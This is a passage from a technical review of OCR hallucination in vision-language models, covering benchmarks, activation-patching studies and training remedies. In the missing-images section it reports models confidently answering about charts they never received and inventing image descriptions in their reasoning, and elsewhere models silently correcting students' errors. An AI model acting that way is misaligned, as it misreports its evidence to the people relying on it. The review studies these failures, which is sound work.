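The absurd substitutions in the DeepSeek-OCR study fit the second pattern. They lowered average precision by 11.3 points in Tiny mode, 3.7 in Small and only 0.6 in Base. These pages consist mostly of real or word-like strings, so they avoid many of the problems with random text. The averages are more trustworthy than the results for particular page lengths, since only 12 of the 112 pages had more than 1,300 tokens. In one group of these long pages, precision in Tiny mode fell from 64.5% to 1.9% with the substitutions, probably because the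 model broke down on one or two pages.

*MonkeyOCRv2* reports a more direct test on other models, comparing accuracy on normal text and on text with scrambled characters as resolution was lowered in steps from 1,288 to 448. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (a small specialised model from early 2026) was only 3.6 points less accurate on scrambled text than on normal text at the highest resolution, but 31.0 points less accurate at the lowest. The model could evidently copy unfamiliar strings when it saw them clearly, so unfamiliarity and awkward tokens can't explain most of the gap at low resolution. Accuracy on scrambled text fell by 51.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and by 56.8 for another specialised model, dots.mocr.

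We still can't tell from this what share of ordinary transcriptions is guesswork. Blurred images and unfamiliar text could each be manageable alone but very hard together, even for a program with no language model. But Bayes' rule does predict the widening gap, and because of that gap, a good score on normal text at low resolution is weak evidence of how the same model will handle serial numbers or unusual names.

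The amount of detail the encoder preserves matters as well as the number of pixels. When the same researchers trained their encoder both to support transcription and to reconstruct the page image, the gap at the lowest resolution shrank from 29.3 to 15.3 points.

### DeepSeek's response and its newer model

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the study, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek technique to improve AI's ability to 'read' long texts questioned* (2026). The company released DeepSeek-OCR 2 later in January 2026, but the accompanying report by Wei and colleagues does not address the criticism or include tests on altered text.

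The new model avoids the most extreme compression. It uses between 256 and 1,120 visual tokens, so its minimum matches the old Base mode, and it has no equivalent of Tiny or Small. For larger images, it adds up to six crops of 768 by 768 pixels to a view of the whole page. Its overall score on OmniDocBench v1.5 rose from 87.36 to 91.09, but its text edit distance on newspapers worsened slightly, from 0.131 to 0.139. DeepSeek names the low limit on visual tokens as one likely reason for the worse newspaper result.

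*Jina-OCR-v1* (Xiao, 2026) still uses the original design, combining DeepSeek-OCR's encoder and decoder in a model intended for cheap hardware. By default, the model adjusts the resolution to the page.

DeepSeek-OCR 2 is still unreliable on altered words, even with more visual tokens. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced CHAOS-Bench, a test that changes characters in a few words on images of academic papers and checks whether a model keeps the resulting nonsense words. *MonkeyOCRv2* reports that DeepSeek-OCR 2 preserved 6.3% of them. The best model in those results, a version of MonkeyOCRv2, preserved 17.9%.

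Small type could explain part of such a low score, because each altered word differs from the original by a single letter. Training results on another model suggest that small type isn't the main cause. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 14,400 documents, two fifths of which had altered text, and rewarded it for keeping the altered words. The share of altered words it preserved on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4.0% to 59.9%.

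Training cannot recover a letter that has vanished from the image. For Qwen3.5-2B, at least, most of the altered letters must have been visible in the page images, and the untrained model replaced them anyway. In Bayesian terms, the model gave too little weight to the visual evidence.

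## Blurred, covered and missing text

Filling gaps in text is harder to justify when less of the text is visible. A blurred word's remaining shape and its context can help a model identify it, but the model can only guess at a letter covered by a sticker. In the extreme case, some models answer questions about images they never received.

### Blurred text

Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) argue for letting models use context in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*. They collected 4,013 images of storefronts, street signs, packaging and printed documents, with 7,000 questions about the text. They blurred every image so that each point spread over a patch roughly 20 pixels wide, which made small print unreadable but left large lettering legible.

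All three systems in the study used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM from 2024. In one, Qwen answered directly from the blurred image. In the other two, separate OCR software located and read the text, and Qwen answered from its output. The researchers trained the OCR software, but not Qwen, on blurred text.

| System | Correct answers before blur training | Correct answers after blur training | CER after blur training |
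|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 38.0% | not trained | no transcription |
| PaddleOCR, then Qwen | 32.5% | 42.8% | 42% |
| SA-DBNet and TrOCR, then Qwen | 28.0% | 57.5% | 46% |

The pipeline with the higher character error rate answered more questions correctly. Vatsi and colleagues conclude that a language model can often recover the right answer from context when recognition fails. If the OCR software returns "PHARNACV", Qwen can still identify the kind of shop in the picture. Vatsi and colleagues add that errors in names, numbers and identifiers do the most damage, although they did not report scores by question type.

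The results are weaker evidence of inference from context than they seem. Many recognition errors fall on text irrelevant to the question, so one system can have a higher error rate than another and still give better answers without inferring anything. Asking the same questions again with the text painted out would have measured how much context contributes.

The 57.5% figure is also doubtful. The paper reports a similarity score that counts an exact answer as 1 and gives a near miss partial credit, so the average can't be lower than the share of exact answers. But this pipeline's average is 0.54, below 0.575. Either the two figures come from different sets of answers, or the researchers cleaned up the text differently for each. Before the training on blurred text, both pipelines did worse than Qwen alone, so the study is better evidence about the value of that training than about separate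 OCR software.

Someone who asks what kind of shop is in a blurred photograph wants the most probable answer, and context improves that answer. Context does not help if they ask for the shop's phone number, because the surrounding words do not determine the digits.

### Partly and wholly covered characters

He and colleagues built a test called KIE-HVQA to find out whether models report that they cannot read a character. It has 400 test items and 2,000 training items. In each item, the model sees a damaged receipt, invoice, identity card or similar document and answers a question about a value on it, such as an ID number.

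The researchers took 100 questions from OCRBench, a set of OCR tests, and more from WildReceipt, a collection of receipt images. They also used GPT-4o's image generator to make 200 templates of identity cards and other documents, and added fictional details in Photoshop. They then blurred or covered characters in the answers.

The correct output copies each character, flags it or leaves a space, depending on how much of the character survives. The paper illustrates this rule with the word "Beautiful". In another example, one digit of the carbohydrate content on a nutrition label is covered. A small Qwen model answered "54.1g", while the model that He and colleagues trained returned the 5 and the ".1g" and marked the digit between them as covered.

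Applying this rule requires deciding which characters are still visible. He and colleagues cropped each damaged character out of its image and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B separately whether it was visible. Cropping was a sensible precaution because it hid the rest of the word, so the answer depended on the character's shape. Human experts settled only the cases where the two models disagreed, so a mistake that both models made would have stayed in the answer key. He and colleagues also tested both models against this key.

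#### What the scores measure

The scoring compares the model's output with the correct string:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

Two empty strings score 1. Each model's overall score is the average of its scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
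|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Trained 7B model, supervised stage only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained 7B model, both stages | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

He and colleagues describe the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". The score for clear characters makes that hard to accept, because GPT-4o cannot be worse at reading clear characters than damaged ones, and it scored 163 out of 200 on OCRBench's ordinary questions about this kind of document.

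More likely, GPT-4o did not sort and present the characters as the test requires, which lowers the score sharply. If a model puts a correct five-character value inside a fifty-character sentence, at least 45 characters are surplus, so the similarity is at most 0.1. The trained model had learned the format from thousands of examples, whereas the others had only a prompt.

The formula also takes little off for the errors the test is meant to catch. If the correct output is "5 .1g", with a space for the covered digit, "54.1g" differs from it by one character in five and scores 0.8. For "Beautiful", a model that fills in the covered "ti" as if it had read the letters still scores 0.78 for the final answer. So neither a low score nor a fairly high one shows how much a model invented. The share of covered characters that each model left blank would measure this directly.

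Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models have identical scores in every column. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have a final-answer score of 26.77 on identity cards, although Gemini scored about 47 on clear and unclear characters there and Claude scored much lower. If the 26.77 belongs to Claude, Gemini's average should be higher.

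The ranking also varies by type of document. Gemini averaged 55.12 on the OCRBench items, close to the 57.25 of the 7B model after its supervised stage, but 26.89 on WildReceipt. The overall averages match these separate results only if WildReceipt has about 60% of the weight.

These scores come from early-2025 models that have all since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model responds to a covered digit. OpenAI's tests with missing images, described below, suggest that newer models do not steadily improve at reporting when visual information is missing.

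#### Training a model to leave a blank

He and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In a supervised stage, they trained it on images of words in random fonts with varying amounts of damage. Each image came with a chain of reasoning that led to the correct output. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these chains from text descriptions by GPT-4o, because DeepSeek-R1 cannot take images as input.

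The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the better ones more probable. The reward is a weighted sum of three similarity scores:

reward = c₁ × unclear characters + c₂ × clear characters + c₃ × final answer

The researchers used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

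advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose the model answers the carbohydrate question four times, inventing the digit three times and leaving a space once. Counting only the final answer, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the answer with the space has an advantage of about 1.7 and each invented one about −0.6. The similarity formula is too lenient for a good test score, but it works as a reward because the method magnifies small differences within a group.

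If all four answers contained an invented digit and earned the same reward, none would have an advantage, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning can encourage the model to leave blanks only if it already does so occasionally. The supervised stage makes that possible. It also accounts for most of the improvement, raising the average score to 52.20 from a doubtful 21.53 for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning added another 5.85 points.

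All three parts of the reward seem to matter. Rewarding only the clear characters gave a score of 44.15 on unclear ones, rewarding only the final answer gave 54.06, and the full reward gave 61.34.

Training the model to leave blanks evidently did not stop it from reading undamaged text. On ordinary OCRBench questions, it scored 180, 179 and 183 in three categories, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original model.

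### Damaged documents and their originals

Hwang and colleagues built DocHallu, a test set of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images covering three document tasks. The pairs let researchers check whether a model that gives a wrong value for a damaged document also misreads the intact one. In results published in July 2026, every model tested reported information that the damaged image did not support, at higher rates for numbers than for words.

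The difference arises partly because context determines missing words more often than missing digits, so guesses at numbers should be wrong more often. But Hwang and colleagues' definition of a hallucination also covers correct guesses. To the extent that their rates include these, the models must also have been more likely to guess a number than a word. One possible reason is that a label such as "Total" is usually followed by a number in a familiar format, which the model can always produce.

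#### Activation patching

Hwang and colleagues also looked for the part of the model where the fabrications begin. They used activation patching, which takes advantage of the fact that researchers can save and overwrite the numbers a neural network computes at each layer, called its activations. With a pair of images, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and save its activations.
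2. Run it on the damaged image and record the wrong answer.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the correct one, then try other places.

If patching one place restores the correct answer, the difference between the two runs at that place was enough to cause the error. Hwang and colleagues found that the fabrications were strongly associated with errors arising in the vision encoder. These errors could spread and grow as the language model wrote its answer.

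This does not necessarily mean that the encoder is at fault. Activations saved from the original image contain the missing text, so pasting them into the damaged run gives the model the answer. That would work even if the encoder had correctly represented the smudge as a smudge and the language model alone had invented the reading. Patching would point to the encoder in both cases, because the activations for the two images first differ there.

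To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to examine the vectors for the damaged area. If these closely resembled the vectors for a particular digit, the encoder would be passing on false information. The model that He and colleagues trained can mark covered characters, so the vectors can indicate that something is covered, at least after training.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching to study a related problem, in which models report objects that are not in the picture. In all five models, it found one group of components that mattered more when the model was right and another that was more active when it hallucinated. The second group made up 22% of the significant components in InternVL3-8B and 65% in Llama-3.2, and in LLaVA it spanned the full depth of the network. No single stage therefore seems to be responsible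 for invented objects. Invented text may arise differently, since damage to a document removes evidence before the model processes it.

#### Filtering the answers

Hwang and colleagues also tried using a language model to filter suspected fabrications out of the answers. This reduced users' exposure to fabrications by 36% on average and by 88% in the best case.

A filter that checks only the text is unlikely to catch a plausible number. On the imaginary receipt with the faded total, the invented 19.25 would pass an arithmetic check. A filter can also reject correct answers, and a more cautious one will reject more of them, so users need to know how many correct answers it rejects as well as how much it reduces their exposure to fabricated readings.

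### Blank pages

Taghadouini and colleagues trained LightOnOCR-2 on pages transcribed by VLMs, including some blank pages. The VLMs sometimes responded to a blank page with a stock message saying that the page was empty. A model trained on these messages would have added them to its own transcriptions even though they were not on the page, so the developers replaced them with an empty string.

They also kept the blank pages in a separate pool, which let them choose how many to mix back into the training data. They distorted these pages more heavily than ordinary ones, for example by corrupting pixels and warping the image, which probably helps the model ignore dust, creases and scanner noise.

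The developers' results do not show how much training on blank pages helped. The share of outputs stuck in repetition loops fell from 1.14% to 0.50% after a later stage of reinforcement learning, but that stage penalised loops directly, and the model had already trained on blank pages before it. To isolate the effect of the blank pages, the developers would have to train the same model without them and compare the two models on empty scans.

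A blank patch on a full page is probably harder for a model to handle than a blank page, because the surrounding words can suggest a continuation and the model has already started writing when it reaches the gap. For example, the words "Thank you for your" before a coffee stain suggest what might come next. The same is true of archive pages, where Gardella and colleagues found that models invented text over unreadable patches. The LightOnOCR-2 results don't show that learning to stop on blank pages carries over to such gaps. The rule that He and colleagues trained is closer to what these cases need, because it applies to each character.

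### Missing images

A model may be asked about an image it never received, because an upload failed or a program attached the wrong file. OpenAI tests for this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. The only honest response is then to point out that there is no chart.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, reports that its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about missing charts 86.7% of the time, against 9% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI suggests that o3 learned this behaviour in training, where reasoning models can earn high rewards by sounding sure of an uncertain answer. To counter it, OpenAI removed important content from some requests while training GPT-5 and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

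The improvement did not carry over to the next two models, which have much higher rates in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). The update separates prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from more lenient ones.

| Model | Answers about missing charts, strict format | Answers about missing charts, lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
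| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes the result for GPT-5.2 partly to the strict prompts. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the image is missing without breaking the format, and GPT-5.2 followed the format. The strict prompts can't fully explain the result, because GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions when the format was lenient. The same conflict applied to GPT-5.1, but the format made almost no difference to its results.

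GPT-5's 9% may not be directly comparable with the later figures. In August OpenAI counted responses it classified as deceptive, but in December it described the test as measuring whether the model attempted an answer. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 is safer because both figures come from the same table, and GPT-5.2 did clearly worse on this test.

Strict formats matter for field extraction because developers often require a number in every field. If the page is missing or the field is empty, this requirement makes the model more likely to invent one. Allowing the value "missing" lets the model follow the format without inventing a number, although the lenient results show that a model may not use the option.

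#### Answers that look as if they came from an image

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that when models answered without an image, their reasoning often described a picture that would lead to the answer they chose. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those they wrote when given a real image. A detailed description of a chart is therefore no evidence that the model received the chart.

Models sometimes answer correctly without an image. Their accuracy rose significantly when the prompt included the test's name, which suggests that they had learned patterns from published test questions. A high score on a public test of documents or charts may therefore include some answers that the models produced without using the images.

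The same thing could happen when an image is present but the model makes little use of it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) runs each model with and without the image, and compares the two answers to label the one given with the image as image-based or not. It then tests whether this label can be predicted from the model's internal activations. If so, software with access to the activations could flag suspect answers without running the model twice.

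The paper acknowledges that the label is only an approximation. Suppose an invoice shows a tax rate of 20%. A model might answer "20%" without the image because that rate is common, and give the same answer with the image because it read the figure correctly. Only changing the printed rate would show whether the model had read it.

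## Legible text rewritten into familiar words

Rewriting differs from gap-filling because the correct letters are in the image. Researchers test for this by showing models misspellings on sharp pages, false sums in clear handwriting or nonsense words on signs, and checking whether the models copy the text as written or replace it with the normal version.

### The FaithC4 test

Lee and colleagues, who work at Amazon, built the FaithC4 test from 1,455 passages of web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters in each passage and rendered it as a single clear page. They made the changes in three ways, here applied to the word "standard":

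- Scrambling shuffles the inner letters ("sdanartd").
- Look-alike substitution replaces letters with similar ones ("stsndord").
- Random substitution replaces them with any letters ("xkpmewqi").

FaithC4 has no scrambled Chinese version because Chinese does not separate words with spaces. It leaves numbers and very short words unchanged, so it does not test whether models change numbers.

Fifteen systems transcribed both the normal and the altered pages. The general-purpose VLMs received a prompt to transcribe all the text, with no mention of errors. For ten of the systems, the table shows how many percentage points higher the word error rate (WER) was on altered English pages than on normal ones.

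| System | Type | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised VLM | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised VLM | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 2.29 | 1.95 | 0.81 |
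| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.31 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised VLM | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as the traditional programs and never turned a scrambled word back into the original, so a general-purpose VLM does not necessarily rewrite what it reads. Accuracy on normal pages does not predict whether a model will rewrite altered text. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of the words on unaltered English pages, but Qwen3.5-4B's word error rate rose far more on altered ones.

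Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional OCR is the most robust in all three languages, followed by OCR-specialised VLMs and then general-purpose ones, but the individual results fit this ranking only loosely. In English, the specialised olmOCR-2 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B made slightly fewer errors on altered pages than on normal ones. On Korean pages with random substitutions, Tesseract's WER rose by 3.59 points, more than any other system's, although it already misread 40% of words on normal Korean pages. Testing a system on altered text is a better way to judge it than relying on its type.

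Larger models were not more faithful in Lee and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models with up to 30 billion. In both families, the two-billion-parameter version had the smallest average rise in errors.

### How often the models restored the original word

Lee and colleagues also classified the errors on scrambled English words. Rewriting accounted for 58.6% of the errors for olmOCR-2, 53.7% for LightOnOCR-2, 31.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 24.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It accounted for none of the errors for Gemini-3-Flash, Tesseract or docTR.

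The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all the altered words, which cannot be right. The table's four categories (rewritten, close, moderate and wrong) add up to 100%, with none for correct answers, so that description would mean Tesseract misread every altered word.

Converting them into a rewriting rate requires the error rate on altered words. Lee and colleagues give this as 4.81% for olmOCR-2 on scrambled words, which would mean that it rewrote about 2.8% of them. But that error rate is doubtful too, because the same analysis found many new errors on the unaltered words of the same pages. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unaltered words rose 7.3-fold, from 0.40% to 2.93%, when other words on the page were scrambled. The scrambled words had an error rate of only 3.95%, so in this analysis they were not much harder to read than the unaltered words around them.

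Other results in the paper suggest that altered words were much harder to read than that. In a separate test, described below, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word on each page. The table compares its error rates on that test with those from the page analysis. The middle column gives an estimated error rate for altered words, calculated by dividing the rise in WER by the share of words altered. This assumes that all the additional errors fell on altered words.

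| Alteration | Error rate in the page analysis | Estimate if all new errors fell on altered words | Error rate on one highlighted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 3.95% | about 45% | 30.8% |
| Look-alike | 4.30% | about 39% | 37.2% |
| Random | 1.77% | about 32% | 23.8% |

The estimates are far closer to the highlighted-word results. The page analysis may have mislocated the altered words and assigned many of their errors to neighbouring words. In that case, the 7.3-fold increase would be largely an artefact, and olmOCR-2 would have rewritten many more than 2.8% of scrambled words. This comparison can't confirm this, because reading one word is a different task from transcribing a page. The rise in WER is a safer result because it does not depend on how errors are assigned to words.

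### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues used the highlighted-word test to help find where rewriting begins in the model. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name it, both with the normal word and with each kind of alteration.

Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers. In each, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector. Lee and colleagues measured how much attention went to the highlighted word as the model began its answer. They also compared the feed-forward outputs for the normal and altered pages at the last input token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

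When a word's letters were scrambled, attention to it rose to 2.14 times the normal level in layer 4 and 1.93 times in layer 32, although it fell in some middle layers. Lee and colleagues infer that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it. However, the model did not rewrite most of the words in these averages. Nearly all the rewriting occurred in one group of words, which received slightly less attention than the others, so the model may not have detected the alteration in those cases.

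Similarity was a better predictor. It stayed above 0.999 through layer 12, then fell to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters in the final layer. The model rewrote 20 of the 409 scrambled words in the analysis. Nineteen of these were in the quarter with the highest similarity, and none were in the lower half. The model therefore rewrote nearly one in five words in the top quarter. The paper gives this rate as 4.66%, which is 19 divided by all 409 words.

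Rewriting therefore happened when the altered word produced almost the same internal state as the normal word. This doesn't show that the similarity caused the rewriting, because the final layer comes immediately before the output. A model about to write "problem" for both pages should have similar vectors there, whatever led it to that answer. Activation patching could test whether the similarity causes the rewriting.

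The model rewrote 18 of the 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling moves more letters in a long word, which may make it look less like the original. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters, but 20 rewritten words are too few to locate one. Finding none in 138 is compatible with a true rewrite rate of up to about 2% for longer words, and other models may behave differently.

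The model never restored a word whose letters had been replaced at random, presumably because nothing in the image indicated the original. It still miscopied about a quarter of these words, so unfamiliar strings cause errors even when no rewriting is possible. The same problem affects the random-text pages that Liang and colleagues used to test DeepSeek-OCR.

### Telling the model not to correct

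One possible remedy is to tell the model to copy mistakes. Lee and colleagues warned two models that the page might contain typos or random characters, and instructed them to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing.

| Model and prompt | WER on normal pages | Rise when scrambled | Total WER when scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | 2.04 points | 2.33% |
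| Qwen3-VL-4B, "do not correct" | 0.66% | 1.07 points | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25% | 1.48 points | 1.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, "do not correct" | 0.34% | 1.04 points | 1.38% |

Lee and colleagues report that the instruction reduced the rise in errors by roughly 30 to 50%. The total error rate fell less, by 26% and 20% on scrambled pages, because both models made more mistakes on normal pages when they had been warned about errors. For Qwen3-VL-4B, WER on normal pages more than doubled. (The rises with the ordinary prompt are smaller than in the main results for the same models, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

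Lee and colleagues also turned on the models' step-by-step reasoning together with this instruction. The rise on scrambled pages hardly changed, from 1.07 to 1.21 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.04 to 1.07 for Qwen3.5-4B. But Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning text, and Qwen3.5-4B left the space for it empty, so the experiment did not test the researchers' conclusion that transcription does not benefit from deliberation.

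Another option is to separate reading from interpretation. Lee and colleagues tested this by extracting Amazon product identifiers, which are ten-character codes such as B0CNSR37BD, from 150 real documents. In one setup, a VLM extracted the codes directly from the page images. In the other, OCR software or an OCR-specialised VLM transcribed the pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the codes in the text. The median F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed codes, was 68.6% for direct extraction and 93.5% with separate transcription.

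The comparison favours separate transcription because the models that read the page images directly were small and had to find the codes without Claude's help. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, still reached 93.8%. A fairer test would also have given Claude the page images directly.

### False sums in handwriting

Most of the models in FaithC4 are small, and many users now have stronger ones. *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) tested three recent commercial models on handwritten arithmetic. If a student writes 37 × 9 = 533 and a model transcribes it as 37 × 9 = 333, the model has replaced the student's mistake with the correct product.

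Kawakatsu and Ishiyama assembled such equations from recorded pen strokes, so they knew which digits each image contained. Every false equation differs from a true one by a single digit. They count a transcription as a repair if it gives the true equation.

Some repairs will be accidental, since a model that often confuses 5 and 3 will sometimes turn 533 into 333 without doing any arithmetic. To estimate how many, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama replaced the operator with a triangle, which makes the equation meaningless, and recorded how often each model misread each digit. They then calculated how many repairs these confusions alone would produce. They counted a model as repairing beyond chance if the lower end of the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected repairs was above 2.

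Each model read 300 false equations three times. The table gives the results for the commercial models and two of the ten open ones.

| Model | Repairs in 900 readings | Expected from digit confusions | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72 (8.0%) | 3.7 | 19.5 (9.1 to 32.6) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 (3.3%) | 2.4 | 12.7 (4.6 to 38.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31 (3.4%) | 4.0 | 7.7 (3.7 to 15.3) |
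| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 (1.2%) | 1.6 | 6.8 (2.1 to 28.1) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 (1.1%) | 2.9 | 3.5 (0.8 to 7.5) |

Nine of the ten open models and GPT-6 Luna passed the threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 barely passed it, in a test that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama added after the planned ones. GPT-6.1 Sol made too few errors of any kind for a clear result. When a teacher uses such a model for grading, every repair hides a mistake that the grading was meant to find, so even rates of 1 to 8% matter.

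When asked to transcribe a whole equation, all ten open models repaired some digits that they had read correctly, from identical pixels, when asked for the digit alone. Unclear handwriting therefore doesn't explain the repairs. The models could also copy false equations. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama supplied the equations as typed text, the open models repaired at most 0.7% of them. The repairs depended on the combination of an image and a request for the full equation.

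The evidence is weaker for realistic images. When the equations were made to look like poor scans, seven of the ten open models passed, one short of the threshold set in advance. On photographs of handwritten solutions, models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7 to 32% of readings. They substituted another wrong value, equally far from the one on the page, only three times. Chance misreading therefore seems to explain few of the corrections, but the method for predicting chance corrections was very inaccurate for the photographs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

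*OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) also gives examples of models correcting students' mistakes when transcribing them. Gardella and colleagues found that such corrections are inconsistent on historical documents. Qwen 3.6 corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes".

### Signs and labels

On signs, a model has fewer surrounding words to guess from, but the place and the object can suggest what the text should be. After their "MMOTEL" and "PULLa" demonstrations, Liu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench, which has 1,740 examples from seven public image collections. They chose images with isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings, which a model cannot easily guess.

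The test has two parts. In one, the model lists the words in the image. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include words from elsewhere in the picture and strings with similar letters. The final score is the average of the F1 scores on the two parts. People scored 96.8, GPT-4o scored 45.3 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, scored 48.3.

The test shows that the models read text without familiar words far less well than people do, but the scores do not measure rewriting directly. F1 falls when a model misses a word as well as when it invents one, and the images include covered and low-contrast text. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

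#### Layers that attend to the text

Liu and colleagues then looked for differences between layers. For each wrong answer, they found the first incorrect token and used the model's output stage to convert each layer's internal vector into token probabilities. This gave a score for how strongly the layer favoured the wrong token:

hallucination score = p(wrong token) / [p(wrong token) + p(correct token)]

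For each layer, Liu and colleagues also calculated the share of attention among image tokens that went to the areas containing text. Layers with a higher share tended to have lower hallucination scores, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three datasets (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The researchers suggest that attention to the text prevents hallucination, but the attention share and the hallucination score could both vary with a layer's depth in the network.

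Their remedy uses this pattern without retraining the model. It has two parts, ZoomText and Grounded Layer Correction, and works as follows:

1. ZoomText selects the 128 image tokens that receive the most attention from the question in the final layer.
2. It compares the attention among these tokens in the first and last layers, and discards those for which it changes little, on the assumption that they are background.
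3. Grounded Layer Correction finds the layer with the most attention on the remaining tokens.
4. It mixes that layer's vectors into the final ones before the model chooses a token.

The mixture is

new vector = 0.9 × final-layer vector + 0.1 × selected-layer vector

The table compares this with other remedies on TextHalu-Bench.

| Method | Mini-Monkey | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.5 | 48.3 |
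| Prompt to check the first answer against the image | 46.8 | 48.5 |
| Training on about 10,000 images with edited text | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| ZoomText and Grounded Layer Correction | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Grounded Layer Correction with a separate text detector | 50.4 | 53.4 |

Even with gains of 4.1 and 5.5 points, both models remain far below people. A third model, LLaVA-NeXT, gained only 0.6, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its weak reading ability. The correction can use only information already present in some layer. It made Qwen2.5-VL about a third slower, while the checking prompt more than doubled the running time and gained 0.2 points.

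Giving the selected layer more weight could further improve word listing, but it worsened answers to questions about the text. The final layers evidently contribute knowledge that helps with meaning, even though they also make rewriting more likely.

#### Training on altered text

Training can have a much larger effect than the one-point gains in the table. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B to keep altered words on academic pages and also tested it on GlitchText, which puts errors into familiar English and Chinese passages on a plain background. After training, the model corrected 3.4% of the errors, down from 14.9%.

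They used the reinforcement learning method GRPO and added guidance from a teacher model that was given the correct text instead of the image. The guidance became weaker as the trained model improved, because by then it was doing more harm than good on many tokens. Most of the benefit came from GRPO, which on its own reduced corrections to 4.2%, compared with 10.7% for ordinary supervised training on example transcriptions.

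The model also improved on ordinary documents, with its OmniDocBench v1.6 score rising from 80.1 to 91.2. Faithful copying and good general transcription are therefore compatible, at least at this model size. Liu and colleagues saw smaller gains, possibly for several reasons, since they trained other models on photographs and did not use reinforcement learning.

### Ancient Greek and Arabic editions

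Most of the languages in these tests have plenty of training data. Karamolegkou and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, studied two harder cases, using 90 pages from printed editions of Ancient Greek and about 3,200 lines from Arabic books. On these real scans, the traditional program Kraken had the lowest median character error rate (CER) in both languages, with 4.1% in Greek, where the VLM LightOnOCR tied it, and 3.1% in Arabic. Kraken had been trained on similar books.

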